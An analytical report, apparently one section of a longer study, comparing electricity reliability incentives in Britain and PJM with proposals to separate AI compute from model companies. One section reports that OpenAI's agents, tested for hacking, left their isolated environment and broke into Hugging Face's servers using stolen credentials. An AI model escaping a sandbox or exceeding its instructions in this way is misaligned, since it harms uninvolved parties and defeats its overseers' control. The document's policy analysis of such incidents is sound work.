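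Storm Arwen, in November 2021, mostly damaged local lines in Scotland and northern England. About a million customers lost power, and nearly 4,000 homes had none for more than a week.

On March 20, 2025, a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London. NESO's *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) found that 71,655 customers lost power, including Heathrow Airport, which closed.

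Such events add little to a national average across about 30 million customers, as the table shows. The North Hyde row is based on the assumption that every affected customer was without power for ten hours.

| Event | Outage | Minutes added per customer nationally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 1.1 million customers for 45 minutes | 1.7 |
| Storm Arwen, longest outages only | 4,000 homes for a week | 1.3 |
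| North Hyde | 71,655 customers for ten hours | 1.4 |

A company could offset any of these by shortening many ordinary outages by a few minutes each. An average per customer also counts an airport the same as a house.

The local network company could not have prevented the 2019 power cut or the North Hyde fire, because both began elsewhere on the system. Storm Arwen is a fairer test of the interruption scheme, although the scheme is designed to exclude severe weather. Guaranteed payments to customers matter more than the scheme for long outages in storms. By 2021 the limit on these payments in severe weather had risen to £700 per customer, and the network companies agreed to lift it for Storm Arwen.

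### The fault at North Hyde

National Grid's transmission business owned the transformer. In July 2018 an oil sample from one of its bushings, the insulated connectors that carry current into the transformer, contained high moisture levels. Under the company's guidance, such a reading indicated "an imminent fault" and the bushing should be replaced. Staff recorded the result, but nobody acted on it.

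National Grid then postponed the transformer's routine maintenance several times. In 2021 it prioritized work it considered riskier, and in 2022 and 2024 faults on other equipment meant the transformer had to stay in service. The next attempt was due in November 2025. Routine maintenance did not include another oil test, but NESO thinks it could have given staff a chance to do one.

The bushing failed nearly seven years after the warning, and the oil caught fire. Heat and debris damaged the neighboring transformer, which shut down 28 minutes later and disconnected a third transformer on the same circuit. The fire suppression system had been out of order since at least 2022, though NESO could not establish whether a working system would have helped.

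National Grid's performance measures showed little sign of trouble. The company had scored the transformer at 12.7 on a scale where 100 means the end of its working life, but the score left out bushings because they are replaceable. After the fire, 87 percent of its transformers were within their normal maintenance schedule, above the company's goal of 85 percent.

NESO's account points to poor follow-up more than a shortage of money. Ofgem had allowed National Grid £18.65 million for advanced monitoring equipment, but the company decided North Hyde did not qualify for it. The state-owned company that built the substation in 1968 also ran the power plants at the time, yet it put the two transformers close together with no fire barrier, so separation from power plants doesn't explain the neglect either.

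Coordination did fail between Heathrow and the grid's operators. Heathrow had three independent supply points, but losing one would stop critical systems, and switching to another would take 10 to 12 hours. Heathrow knew this and considered such a loss unlikely. NESO, National Grid and the local network company said they had not known how seriously losing one supply point would affect the airport.

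### Can incentives reach rare failures?

In principle, a payment per minute covers rare outages as well as common ones. If the hypothetical company with 2 million customers had an outage the size of North Hyde and the scheme counted it in full, its average time lost per customer would rise by about 21 minutes and it would lose £4.3 million. But if such an outage happens once in fifty years, the expected penalty is only about £86,000 a year. The chance of avoiding one in a given five-year price period is 90 percent, so a manager who skips precautions against it will probably look efficient.

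A higher payment per minute would strengthen the incentive, but companies would also gain or lose more through luck. Checking the condition of equipment is more direct, if someone follows up on the results. NESO recommended regular reviews of unresolved faults, and its *North Hyde Review* reports that the government is taking forward all of NESO's recommendations.

Ofgem can also punish neglect directly. In July 2025 it opened an investigation into National Grid, calling the cause of the fire preventable, and the case was still open in March 2026. But an outside audit of selected substations found that maintenance policies broadly followed good industry practice and that staff recorded their work accurately (Ofgem, *Independent Asset Audit on critical National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) substation assets*, 2026).

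Ofgem (2026) announced that National Grid would pay £20 million over failures at its Harker substation in Cumbria. That is almost as much as the net interruption penalties for all 14 local networks combined in 2024–25.

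## Did PJM's capacity payments make separated generators ready for extreme cold?

Britain's interruption payments exclude severe storms. PJM, the largest ISO in the United States, instead pays power plants to be available and penalizes them if they fail in an emergency. Critics of Texas's energy-only market often recommend this remedy. But when Winter Storm Elliott hit in December 2022, about a quarter of PJM's capacity failed. Plants have done better in later cold spells, partly because PJM stopped relying on penalties alone.

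### How the auction works

PJM runs the grid for more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, according to PJM (2026). Merchant companies own many of the plants on that grid, and utilities and cooperatives own others.

Each year PJM estimates how much capacity it needs to keep shortages to about one day in ten years. It then holds an auction, normally three years ahead. Plant owners offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every accepted plant receives the same price unless congested transmission lines divide the region. The companies that supply customers pay for the capacity.

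Prices are in dollars per megawatt-day (MW-day). At $100, a plant with 500 megawatts (MW) of accepted capacity earns $18.25 million a year on top of its energy sales. Winterization costs the hypothetical plant much less, $4 million a year, but the payment encourages it only if the owner loses money when the plant fails in the cold.

### The polar vortex of January 2014

On the evening of January 7, 2014, demand in PJM reached a winter record of 141,312 MW, according to EC&M's *PJM Grid Meets Month-long Challenges Of Cold January* (2014). At 7 p.m., 40,200 MW of plants, or 22 percent of capacity, were on forced outage, compared with a historical average of 7 percent.

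PJM's *Cold Weather Resource Performance Improvement Education* (2014) shows that coal plants accounted for 34 percent of the lost capacity, breakdowns at gas plants for 24 percent, and interruptions to their gas supply for 23 percent. Plants that PJM had not scheduled the day before made up 86 percent of the capacity without fuel (PJM 2014). An owner who buys gas before PJM schedules the plant may have to resell it at a loss, but an owner who waits may find none for sale.

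These failures cost the owners little. FERC's *Order on Proposed Tariff Revisions* (2015) puts that winter's penalties at 0.6 percent of capacity revenue. Under the old rules, PJM measured a plant's performance over about 500 peak hours a year, according to IJGlobal, so a plant could fail on the worst night and make up for it on ordinary days. PJM also excused many failures that owners could not control.

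The auction discouraged owners from preparing for extreme cold. They could not include the cost of guaranteed gas pipeline space in their offers. PJM argued that changing this rule would not be enough, because an owner who paid for pipeline space would have to offer a higher price and could lose to a rival who took no precautions.

### A penalty for the worst hours

In June 2015 FERC approved a reform called Capacity Performance, which PJM phased in and applied to all capacity from 2020–21. It works much like the penalty that Joskow and Tirole proposed. For each hour of a declared emergency:

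Penalty = (expected output – actual output) × penalty rate

Penalty rate = yearly net cost of new capacity ÷ 30

Expected output is the plant's committed capacity, scaled down if PJM doesn't need all the capacity it has bought. The net cost of new capacity is a new plant's annual cost minus what it would earn from selling energy. The 30 is the number of emergency hours PJM assumed per year.

If the net cost is $300 per MW-day, or $109,500 per MW a year, the penalty rate is $3,650 per megawatt-hour (MWh). PJM limits a plant's yearly penalties to 1.5 times the net cost, or $164,250 per MW here. A plant that produced nothing would reach that limit after 45 hours.

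PJM pays the money it collects to plants that produce more than expected, including plants that sold no capacity in the auction. It excuses a plant only if PJM had approved the plant's maintenance or had chosen not to run the plant for reasons other than the limits or high price its owner set, so a plant that runs out of gas is not excused.

Companies disagreed about whether to divide by 30 hours. PJM had 23 emergency hours in 2013–14 but only nine in the previous three years combined. Exelon, a large power company, wanted to divide by 20, which would raise the rate in this example to $5,475. Other owners thought the penalties were already harsh enough to discourage investment.

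The table shows why the number matters. It assumes the $3,650 rate and a capacity price of $50 per MW-day, the actual price for 2022–23. It also assumes that the plant never runs in an emergency and that PJM needs all the capacity it bought.

| Emergency hours in the year | Capacity revenue per MW | Penalty per MW | Net result per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $18,250 | $10,950 | $7,300 |
| 5 | $18,250 | $18,250 | $0 |
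| 23 | $18,250 | $83,950 | –$65,700 |
| 45 or more | $18,250 | $164,250 | –$146,000 |

Emergencies averaged three hours a year before 2013–14. At that rate, a plant that failed in every emergency would still make money from the capacity market. FERC's chairman, Norman Bay, objected to the reform partly because he thought plants could perform badly and still make substantial profits, according to Pierce Atwood's *FERC Approves PJM's Capacity Performance Proposal*.

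Results from the first cold winters under the phased-in rules were encouraging, but those winters were not a severe test. Delaware Business Now (2018) reported far fewer forced outages in a recent cold snap than in the winter of 2014–15, but attributed part of the improvement to a milder wind chill.

### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott arrived on the Friday before Christmas 2022. Preliminary figures from PJM (2023) show generator outages rising from about 12,000 MW earlier that day to 34,500 MW by night and 46,000 MW on Saturday. PJM had less than an hour's warning, or none, of more than 92 percent of these outages. Early on Saturday it cut exports, asked the public to use less electricity and called on customers who had agreed to reduce demand in an emergency, but it did not have to shed load.

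The lost plants made up 24 percent of PJM's capacity, a slightly higher share than in 2014, and gas plants accounted for about 70 percent of the outages, according to Utility Dive. The main problem was equipment, not a lack of gas. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), a presentation by the independent firm that monitors PJM's market, puts fuel-related outages at about 9,500 MW at their peak and equipment problems at 28,000 MW. Even if every fuel-related outage was at a gas plant, fuel would explain only about 30 percent of the gas capacity lost.

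PJM's capacity auction for 2022–23 left it with a reserve margin of 19.9 percent on paper, well above the target of 14.9 percent.

The penalties came to about $1.8 billion. Utility Dive reports that this was 83 percent of what the roughly 750 penalized plants and other suppliers earned from the capacity market that year. Owners filed 15 complaints with FERC. Some argued that PJM had forecast demand badly or had not followed its own emergency procedures. Others argued that PJM had penalized plants it never asked to run.

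FERC's *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement* (2023) cut the penalties by 31.7 percent, to about $1.2 billion. Owners whose plants had performed well lost the same amount in bonuses. Constellation, which was due a large bonus, first opposed settlement talks but later supported the deal because it reduced uncertainty.

FERC reasoned that a settlement was better than years of litigation. But owners also learned from the settlement that they might be able to negotiate part of a large penalty and might never receive part of a bonus.

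### Why the penalties were not enough

Nobody knows how many more plants would have failed under the old rules. The penalties may have prevented some outages, but they did not make the fleet ready for a storm like Elliott.

The most likely reason is that owners expected few emergencies. Suppose the hypothetical 500-MW plant would lose 50 hours of production in a severe freeze that comes once in twenty years on average. It would miss sales at $1,000 per MWh and pay penalties at $3,650 per MWh. Winterizing the plant costs $4 million a year.

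| Penalties in the freeze | Expected yearly gain from winterization |
|---|---|
| All 50 hours count, up to the yearly limit | $5.4 million |
| The same, after a 31.7 percent cut | $4.1 million |
| Only 25 of the 50 hours count | $3.5 million |

Winterization is clearly profitable in the first row, barely breaks even in the second and loses money in the third. An owner has to guess all of this in advance. In July 2023 FERC let PJM narrow its definition of an emergency, so penalties now apply only when reserves run short and PJM has also taken certain emergency steps. The change protects owners from penalties when the grid has power to spare, but because fewer hours will count, it also gives them less reason to prepare unless the hourly penalty rate rises to match.

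Gas supply was partly beyond the plant owners' control, since penalizing a power plant can't keep another company's gas wells from freezing. During Elliott, gas production in the Northeast fell by about 30 percent, according to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026).

The rules also let owners sell capacity that was unlikely to help in a sudden freeze. Romero Luna points out that a plant can qualify even if it has only an interruptible gas supply, needs 48 hours to start, or can't start below 10°F. PJM pays such a plant all year and finds out during the emergency whether it works.

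### Integrated utilities in the same storm

Most utilities in the Southeast are still integrated, and several had to shed load during Elliott, including the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority and Duke Energy's utilities in the Carolinas. FERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), written with NERC, treats the plant failures as a recurrence of a known cold-weather problem.

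Duke is a useful case because it has shareholders, unlike the regulated plant owners in the Texas comparison. It could ask state regulators to let it recover winterization costs from customers, yet it still ran short of power.

This does not show that PJM's merchant plants were better prepared. PJM is much larger than its southeastern neighbors and could keep power for its own customers by cutting exports, which may have made its neighbors' shortages worse. A fair test would compare outage rates at similar plants in the same temperatures. PJM's totals can't be used for this because they combine merchant plants with those of utilities and cooperatives. Two cooperatives, in Virginia and Kentucky, were among those that challenged the Elliott penalties.

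### Rating plants by the riskiest hours

PJM counts only part of a plant's full output as capacity. Until 2024–25, it set that part for most fuel-burning plants according to how often they broke down. The owner of a 100-MW plant with a forced outage rate of 5 percent could sell 95 MW of capacity.

That method did not account for many plants failing together in a freeze. Since 2025–26 PJM has instead rated plants by how much they are expected to contribute in the hours when a shortage is most likely. If those hours are mostly on very cold mornings, when a quarter of plants like this one usually fail, the owner can sell only about 75 MW, even if the plant runs well for the rest of the year.

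For the latest auction, PJM rated the new plant it uses as a benchmark at 79 percent of its full output. It also measured its total requirement on the new rating scale, so the lower ratings did not by themselves create a shortage.

The new ratings could do more for winterization than the penalties, because they affect an owner's income every year. If winterization raised the rating of a 500-MW plant by 10 percentage points, the owner could sell another 50 MW of capacity. At the latest price of $325 per MW-day, the extra capacity would earn $5.9 million a year, more than the $4 million cost, even if no freeze came. At the 2022–23 price of $50, it would earn only $0.9 million. The incentive also depends on how much a plant's own record affects its rating. If PJM gave every plant of the same type the same rating, an owner who winterized would share the benefit with those who did not.

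### Higher prices and a shortage

PJM's main problem is now a shortage of capacity. The figures below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Auction total | Reserve margin | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | $50.00 | $3.9 billion | 19.9% | 14.9% |
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
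| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The auction for 2027–28 was the first to miss PJM's requirement since the capacity market began in 2007. The next one, in July 2026, fell short by 6,831 MW. PJM mainly blames rapid growth in demand from very large customers, especially data centers. New plants and upgrades added only 525 MW in the July auction.

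A temporary cap held the price at $325. PJM estimates that without the cap, the price would have been about $555 in most of the region and the total would have risen by $13.3 billion. But PJM would have bought only 77 MW more, because almost every plant on offer had already sold its capacity. PJM warns that the cap may discourage future investment, an effect this calculation can't measure.

PJM also wants to hold a special procurement that would offer new suppliers contracts of up to 15 years. FERC largely accepted the plan in September 2026 but suspended it for five months, mainly over how to share the cost. *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) says that bidding would now open on March 1, 2027, and that large new customers should bear the cost. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) says that utilities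 have lowered their forecasts of large new demand and that analysts think PJM may need to procure as little as 630 MW.

Exelon, which no longer owns power plants, has asked FERC to order a "prompt" auction, held much closer to the delivery year, as Howland (2026) reports in *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*. PJM could then forecast demand more accurately, but companies would not have time to build a new plant between the auction and the delivery year.

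### Winters since Elliott

PA Environment Daily (2024) reports that forced outages peaked at 16,119 MW in the cold weather of January 2024, about a third of the peak during Winter Storm Elliott.

Winter Storm Fern was a harder test in January 2026, with heavy snow and ice and cold that lasted more than a week. Average demand from January 24 to February 2 was 5.6 percent higher than in any earlier ten-day period in PJM's history. PJM puts outages for January 23–31 at 24,273 MW, or about 13 percent of capacity. It had enough power to sell up to 3,000 MW of emergency supplies to MISO and 400 MW to a utility in South Carolina.

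| Measure | Elliott, December 2022 | Fern, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average temperature in PJM | 4°F | 6°F |
| The same, adjusted for wind | –7°F | 0°F |
| Largest outages from fuel problems | 9,500 MW | 1,600 MW |
| Largest outages from equipment problems | 28,000 MW | 18,000 MW |
| Fall in Northeast gas production | 30% | 5% |

Slightly milder weather can't explain all of the improvement in fuel supply. PJM thinks gas producers have protected their equipment better since Elliott. It also now schedules gas plants well before its normal daily market, so that their owners can buy fuel in time. For the weekend of Fern, it had to decide by 9 a.m. on Friday which gas plants it wanted to run until Tuesday morning. Romero Luna credits PJM's precautions since Elliott with the large drop in fuel-related outages.

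PJM paid plants $805 million over ten days to cover the costs of these precautions that market prices did not, or about $27 for each MWh customers used. Customers paid this on top of capacity payments that were already supposed to ensure plants were ready.

Equipment outages fell by 10,000 MW, but it is hard to say why. Owners remembered the Elliott penalties, and PJM notes that new NERC cold-weather standards took effect in October 2025. The less severe wind chill probably helped too.

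Many plants are still not ready for extreme cold. In a 2025 survey, owners reported that about 9,000 MW of capacity could not start reliably between 10°F and 20°F. Romero Luna proposes that PJM accept a plant as capacity only if it can start within a day of being scheduled, or is already running when PJM issues a cold-weather alert.

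## What does the electricity record imply for separated AI compute and model companies?

AI's compute layer consists of the companies that supply chips and data-center capacity, and its model layer consists of the companies that train and offer AI models. Some companies work in both layers, and several authors want the law to forbid this. The electricity record suggests which duties, payments and inspections a separated industry would need. It can't show whether separation would make AI safer, because electricity and AI fail in different ways.

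### Who owns the computers

Compute and models are already partly separated in the AI industry. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own data centers, rent computing capacity to other companies and also develop models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, mainly rent the capacity they use.

OpenAI's capital spending was only $46 million in one quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). Yet a July presentation to investors put its future compute bill at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). A company that built its own data centers on that scale would have spent far more on buildings and equipment. OpenAI gives Microsoft a fifth of its revenue (Mawson, 2026, *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question*).

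Anthropic's IPO filing contains much more detail. By November 10, 2026, the company had agreed to purchases and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with payments running to 2045 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describes its minimum payments to the three largest cloud companies.

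| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | If Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the difference, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel for a breach, or cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

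These suppliers are also investors. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) shows that all three companies have invested in Anthropic, sell its models to their own cloud customers for a fee, and offer competing models. Nvidia, which designs many of the chips, agreed to invest up to $10 billion. The investors have little formal control because Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, Anthropic, 2026).

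Some suppliers also lend money. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt, at 9 percent interest, in place of cash rent for chips, and Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

Anthropic wants to depend less on its competitors. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes a program in which partners provide the land, power and buildings and run the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment for $125.2 billion over five years. This moves Anthropic closer to integration, though it doesn't own the equipment.

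The closest match in electricity is New England, where long contracts tied generators to retail customers after utilities sold their plants. But those contracts committed the generators to supply power at a set price, while Anthropic's contracts mainly commit the buyer to pay.

### Proposals to separate the layers

The most detailed proposal comes from two law professors, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They suggest structural separation between the cloud and the layers above it, meaning that a company that owns a cloud business could not also own a model or application business. Cloud companies would then sell computing capacity as a commodity open to every user, as utilities sell electricity. Narechania and Sitaraman would let one company own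 both chips and cloud if regulators found that this improved service.

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that a cloud company can't favor its own models over a customer's if it has none. They also expect separation to limit the concentration of economic power and encourage innovation in both compute and models. Enforcement would be simple because it would only require checking whether a company owns the forbidden business.

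Their precedent is a 1906 law that stopped railroads from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. A rule that strict would affect more companies than Google. Amazon, for example, could not rent computers to Anthropic while it owned shares in the company. A rule that banned only full ownership would allow those investments and leave their incentives in place.

A milder option would let a company stay in both compute and models if it offered rivals the same terms as its own business. Narechania and Sitaraman consider this second best because regulators would have to monitor the company's conduct. The electricity record gives their view some support. FERC tried equal access in 1996, then pressed utilities to let ISOs run their grids. The Justice Department later investigated whether Entergy had used its lines to shut out rivals.

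The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several other possible ways to separate AI businesses, including bans on cloud companies offering foundation models (large models that others build on) and on chip designers investing in AI developers. Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later led the Federal Trade Commission, made the underlying argument about digital platforms in general, that a company has a conflict of interest if it runs a marketplace and also sells in it.

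*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) analyzes a version of this conflict mathematically. A company that sells both access to its AI model and its own application can put rival applications at a disadvantage without raising the price of access. An integrated utility could do something similar by declaring a line overloaded. But the basic calculation assumes only one supplier, and the problem shrinks when customers can switch easily. The paper also concerns models and applications, so it supports separating compute from models only by analogy.

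None of these authors appears to use electricity as evidence about safety. Narechania and Sitaraman use it as an example of an open commodity, and the op-ed *It's time for the government to regulate AI. Here's how* uses it as an example of a local monopoly that governments regulate closely. The closest they come to a safety argument is about resilience. Sitaraman and Narechania (2023) warned in an earlier brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, that concentration can threaten national security and resilience, and they add in their later article that the failure of a sole supplier could damage critical infrastructure. Separation wouldn't solve that problem by itself, because if three cloud companies gave up their models, there would still be only three cloud companies.

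### The case against separation

Integration can save money and improve products. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a merger between a model developer and a company that adapts the model for customers. The merged company pays no license fee for the model, so it gains more from adapting it and puts more effort into doing so. But it is also tied to its own model, even when a newcomer's would be easier to adapt. Either effect can outweigh the other. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for customers, who may get a more coherent service but find it expensive to leave.

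Most studies of electric utilities also found savings from integration, though they had little direct evidence about separated companies.

Critics can also question whether competition among model developers needs protection. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, finds that no small group of developers dominates the use of advanced models, while three companies hold 63 percent of the cloud market. Tech Policy Press' *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* adds that a monopoly case looks ambitious in such a young industry. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the industry's youth is a reason to set rules before companies can entrench themselves.

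These arguments concern price, choice and innovation. A safety argument against separation is that a company providing both compute and models would know more about misuse and have more to lose from it. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that it can matter a great deal who notices a problem.

### A break-in at a separate company

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in a supposedly isolated environment. KQED reports that OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Hugging Face noticed the attack and stopped it days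 before OpenAI connected it to the test.

OpenAI said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The Iowa Attorney General announced that a coalition of states had demanded more transparency, and Alabama issued a subpoena.

OpenAI's agreement with California already required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, but this did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in. The state imposed the requirement when it cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

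California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. The state argues that these practices endanger critical infrastructure and the public, which would make them a public nuisance under California law. It wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. California still has to prove its claims, and OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

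The incident is poor evidence for or against separating compute from models, because the failure happened in a developer's own testing and OpenAI already rented most of its computing power. It is much better evidence that a developer's mistakes can harm a company that had no say in the developer's precautions.

The suit also uses a different legal theory from the Texas storm cases, in which a court held that generators owed retail customers no duty. California's nuisance claim rests on danger to the public, so the state doesn't need to show that OpenAI had a contract with Hugging Face. Taking away profits would reduce the reward for skipping precautions. But if a company saved $10 million by skipping them and caused $500 million of harm, giving up the $10 million would leave it no worse off than a careful company.

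### Six features compared

| Feature | Finding from electricity | How well it applies to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Instant physical dependence | One company's fault can disable its neighbors within minutes | Weakly |
| A measurable failure | Payments based on outages probably make ordinary outages less common | Well for service interruptions, poorly for safety |
| A common standard | Companies let voluntary precautions lapse, and a written plan may change little | Strongly |
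| A regulator able to inspect | Reactors did not become less safe by the usual measures after utilities sold them | Only with a comparable inspector |
| A coordinator | Coordinators fail when they lack good data or power over other companies | Moderately |
| Harm to outsiders | Owners take too few precautions when others bear most of the loss | Strongly |

A fault in one data center doesn't overload a competitor's the way a failed power line can overload other lines. Anthropic manages chips from several suppliers as a single pool, according to Rijo, so it can move work from one supplier's chips to another's. A developer can also pause training and resume it later.

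The nearest equivalent to a cascade is a fault at a large cloud company, which could interrupt many AI services at once. California's electricity crisis, when utilities had to buy power at short notice, is more relevant here than the 2003 blackout. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term computing power in the third quarter of 2026, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A separated developer needs a supplier's commitment to deliver, especially when the supplier has its own models. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers could put their own needs first.

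Anyone can time an interruption to an AI service, so a regulator could reward or penalize companies for it much as Ofgem does for power cuts. Unsafe behavior has no unit like the customer-minute, and the number of reported cases depends on how hard a developer looks. Suppose two developers' models each misbehave 100 times in a year. One developer searches carefully and reports 80 cases while the other reports 20, so the careful developer looks four times as dangerous. Utilities similarly looked less reliable when they automated their outage records. A fine for each reported case would worsen underreporting, because developers would have less reason to look.

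Neither voluntary advice nor written plans kept Texas power plants running in the cold. A law requiring every AI developer to publish a safety policy could fail for the same reason unless it also required particular tests or results. NERC's standards bind every company on the grid, whatever it owns. No comparably detailed set of rules covers all AI developers and compute suppliers. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the company wants to help develop industry-wide standards, but standards that companies may ignore would have the same weakness as the voluntary advice in Texas.

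The nuclear studies are the most reassuring evidence about separation, but their results depend on a federal agency that could inspect and shut down any reactor. The officials who pursued OpenAI used letters, subpoenas and a lawsuit, all after the harm. An AI inspector would need staff who can test models and the authority to stop a release. Until one exists, the nuclear result is weak evidence about what would happen if AI companies were separated.

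**Coordination.** In the 2003 blackout, neighboring companies each had only part of the information. Similarly, in the break-in, Hugging Face knew about the attack and OpenAI knew about its test, but for days nobody connected the two. A body that received prompt reports of both could have done so. Its job would be easier than an ISO's in one respect, because it would not have to balance supply and demand second by second.

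But an AI coordinator would need information that companies don't publish. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Even Spain's grid operator could not see in real time whether power plants were doing what was required of them, and an AI coordinator that relied on voluntary reports would be in a weaker position.

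Like the Texas plant owners, an AI developer may bear only a small part of the loss when its model harms someone who neither built nor bought it. Of the electricity findings, this one applies most directly to AI. It supports liability, penalties and required precautions for every developer, whether or not it owns its data centers, so it is not by itself an argument for or against separation.

### A supplier that could detect misuse

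Suppose a compute supplier rents capacity to a model developer, and criminals might use the developer's model for a cyberattack that would cost society $2 billion. Watching for warning signs would cost the supplier $5 million a year, plus $3 million in lost profit from honest customers it suspended by mistake. The monitoring would reduce the yearly chance of an attack from 2 percent to 1 percent, which is worth $20 million a year to society.

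An attack would cost the supplier $100 million in lost business and the developer $1 billion. The third column is the supplier's loss multiplied by the reduction of one percentage point.

| Arrangement | Supplier's loss from an attack | Expected yearly saving | Saving minus $8 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate supplier | $100 million | $1.0 million | –$7.0 million |
| Supplier owns 12% of the developer | $220 million | $2.2 million | –$5.8 million |
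| One company owns both | $1.1 billion | $11 million | $3 million |
| Separate supplier that would pay a $1 billion penalty for ignoring the signs | $1.1 billion | $11 million | $3 million |

A separate compute supplier would not monitor the developer. Owning 12 percent of the developer would hardly change that, and Rijo gives 12 percent as the limit on Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Common ownership would make monitoring profitable, and so would a penalty on the supplier. Joskow and Tirole's case for reserve requirements follows the same logic, since a rule can correct the incentive without changing ownership.

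The third row also rests on two uncertain assumptions, that the public would learn of the attack and that the developer's business would suffer. If the company expected nobody to trace the attack to its model, it would have little more to lose than the separate supplier, and it might even hide the warning signs. FirstEnergy neglected its lines despite common ownership.

Separation's one advantage here is that developers could more easily trust their supplier with information if it had no models of its own, much as generators have less to fear from an ISO that owns no plants. A supplier may be able to see how much computing power a customer uses and where its network traffic goes, but it needs the customer's cooperation to learn more. Developers have good reason to refuse that cooperation if the supplier competes with them. Forlini reports that Anthropic tells investors its suppliers may gain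 insight into its business that could inform their own strategies.

The duty to monitor would have to cover every large supplier. A developer using several cloud providers could move a suspicious job away from a provider that asked questions, and each provider would see only part of the activity.

### A developer that delays a release

In the other case, a developer has finished a model that would add $400 million a month to its revenue and need $250 million a month of computing power. The developer could delay the release by three months for more safety testing. This would reduce its own expected losses from accidents by $500 million and outsiders' expected losses by another $1.5 billion.

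| How the developer gets computing power | Revenue lost | Compute cost avoided or recovered | Net cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rents by the month and can cancel | $1.2 billion | $750 million | $450 million |
| It owes fixed payments and has no other use for the capacity | $1.2 billion | $0 | $1.2 billion |
| It owns the data centers and rents out idle capacity at 60% of the usual price | $1.2 billion | $450 million | $750 million |

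The developer gains from the delay only if it can cancel its compute contract. With fixed payments, it loses $700 million by waiting, even though the testing is worth $2 billion in total. An integrated company also loses, but less. Whether separation helps or hurts therefore depends on the contract. A delay would be cheaper if the developer could resell unused capacity, use it for research, or postpone payments when an outside body recommends more testing.

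Flexibility has a price, as Anthropic's short-term capacity shows. Texas plant owners faced a similar choice over guaranteed gas supplies.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, and its customers can reduce their use with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. But it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a delay of a few months would not bankrupt it. If a delay made Anthropic miss the revenue targets attached to Google's money, it could lose funding as well as sales.

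Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some protection. It is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the interests of the people it affects as well as those of its shareholders, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of its board. The directors may therefore accept a costly delay, but the legal form does not reduce its cost. OpenAI's decision to slow down in August suggests that a developer with huge compute bills can still do so, although it made that decision after the break-in, when the political and legal consequences of carrying on had become more serious.

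### Where the comparison breaks down

A merchant power plant that breaks down stops earning money, so its owner has a reason to prevent faults. An unsafe model, however, can keep earning money until someone discovers the problem and acts on it, and it earns more if skipping tests gets it to customers sooner. The evidence on reactors therefore suggests that separate AI companies would work hard to keep their services available, but not that they would work as hard to make them safe.

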